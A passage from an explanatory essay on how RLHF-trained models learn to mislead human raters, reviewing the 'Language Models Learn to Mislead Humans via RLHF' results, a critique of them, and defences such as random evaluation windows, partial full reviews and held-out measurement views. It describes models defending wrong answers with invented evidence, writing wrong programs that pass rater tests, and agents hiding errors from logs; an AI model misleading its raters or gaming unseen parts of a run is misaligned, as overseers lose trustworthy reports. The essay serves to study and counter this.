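Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The paper's summary gives the increases in wrongly approved outputs as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, approval of wrong outputs rose by about 60% in both tasks. The share of wrong outputs that raters caught fell from 59% to 35% for reading with the task-specific reward, and from 70% to 52% for programming.

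After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Some of the wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, even though training hadn't used those tests. The programs had also become harder to read. Raters spent slightly longer on them than on programs written before training (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Models trained to be correct, rather than to satisfy the substitutes, misled people far less often.

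Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the passage's opening, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, it had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

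Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite show this. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They counted this as the end of reward hacking, which is a narrow test because a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They also had no human raters, so they couldn't measure whether people were easier to mislead.

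The programming result seems less vulnerable. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In a reply included in that version, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many developers have to shorten their training material. The original paper didn't mention either choice, so readers could easily have taken the results as typical of ordinary RLHF. The results are better evidence about what happens when the source of the reward sees very little of what it needs to judge. A judge that sees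 an argument but not the passage can reward little besides persuasiveness, and the people who later judged those arguments were much easier to mislead.

### Showing raters more

The most direct solution is to add the missing information to the view. In the CUDA example, the log could include every command the agent ran, so the rater would see the one that discards errors. In the NumPy example, a single line confirming the installation would make the detailed log unnecessary. In both cases, the apparent values would match the true ones.

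The developer has to know what is missing, however, and closing one gap may only lead the agent to exploit another. The new information should also come from a source that the agent can't edit. Lang and colleagues assume that what raters see depends only on what happened, but many agents write the reports that raters read. A longer log can also make raters less likely to notice a fault.

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did. This would help only if the AI answered truthfully, and they point out that nobody had found a reliable way to ensure that.

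### Choosing the view after the run

If raters always read the last four windows of a 400-step run, training does nothing to discourage shortcuts in the other 36. The evaluator can instead choose four windows at random after the run ends, so that raters might see any step.

The penalty for a shortcut has to make up for the low chance of catching it. Suppose a shortcut earns the agent one extra point and is visible in only one window. If raters open that window in 10% of runs and notice the shortcut 80% of the time when they do, they will catch it in 8% of runs, so the penalty must be more than 12.5 points to make the shortcut unprofitable. If the shortcut is visible only when the rater compares two particular windows, they will catch it in about 0.6% of runs, and the penalty must be more than about 160 points.

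Large penalties magnify the effect of false alarms. If raters wrongly flag 5% of sound runs, a 160-point penalty lowers an honest agent's score by an average of eight points per run. Training would then favour anything that prevents false alarms, such as a long justification in every window, which could bring overjustification back. Random windows also don't help with faults that no window shows.

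### Giving some raters full access

Lang and colleagues mention combining cheap partial evaluations with some expensive full ones. A few full evaluations may not be enough if they only contribute to the average reward. In case 1 of the CUDA example, hiding errors earns 3.5 points from a rater with the log and 2.0 from one who knows everything, while logging them earns 2.5 from both. If a random share of runs gets a full evaluation, hiding errors earns more on average until that share reaches two-thirds. In case 2, full evaluations would have to cover about 35% of runs before stopping earned the most on average.

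Full evaluations are more useful if the other raters learn from them. If a small sample shows that nearly every silent log conceals a failure, raters can become suspicious enough that hiding failures no longer benefits the agent. The developer could also use the sample to correct the rewards, much as full reviews can correct an estimated fault rate. In case 2, for example, full evaluations would show that silent logs from agents that stopped deserve 0 points instead of −5.4. But if the agent then started hiding failures, the correction would raise the score for hidden failures too, so the developer has to keep taking new samples during training.

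### Keeping one view out of training

None of these measures guarantees that the agent will stop exploiting gaps in the view, so developers also need a way to tell whether it still does. One option is to keep one view out of training and use it only for measurement. For the software agent, raters could reward runs based on the log while the developer separately checks which packages are on the computer. If scores from the log improve but the number of working installations does not, the agent is probably learning to make the log look better.

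The persuasion experiments depended on measurements of this kind. In the programming task, training used the two easiest tests, and the researchers judged correctness by the full set of tests. Without the full set, they would have seen only that raters approved more programs.

This kind of measurement needs a fairly large sample. With 500 runs before training and 500 after, and about half of them successful, the 95% margin of error on the change is roughly six percentage points. A smaller gap between apparent and actual performance could easily go unnoticed.

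The developer also has to avoid using the held-out view to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one that scores best on that view. Even if all 20 are equally good, the winner's score on 500 runs will be about four points too high by chance. Testing the winner on new runs fixes this error. But if the developer keeps choosing versions this way, it may end up selecting agents that happen to exploit the held-out view.

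Holding out a view that closely resembles the one used in training is also risky. The raters' own tests were new to the programming model, yet its wrong programs often passed them, probably because people tend to write the same kinds of simple test. A check of the computer's state would be harder to pass by accident than another set of simple tests.

Automated detectors need the same caution. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models from their own experiment.

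A drawback of holding a view out of training is that the agent can't learn from it. If the developer has only one view that shows whether the software works, holding it out means rewarding the agent on worse information. A reasonable compromise might be to use that view for training on some tasks and reserve it for measurement on others, although the agent may not behave as well on tasks where the view doesn't affect its reward.
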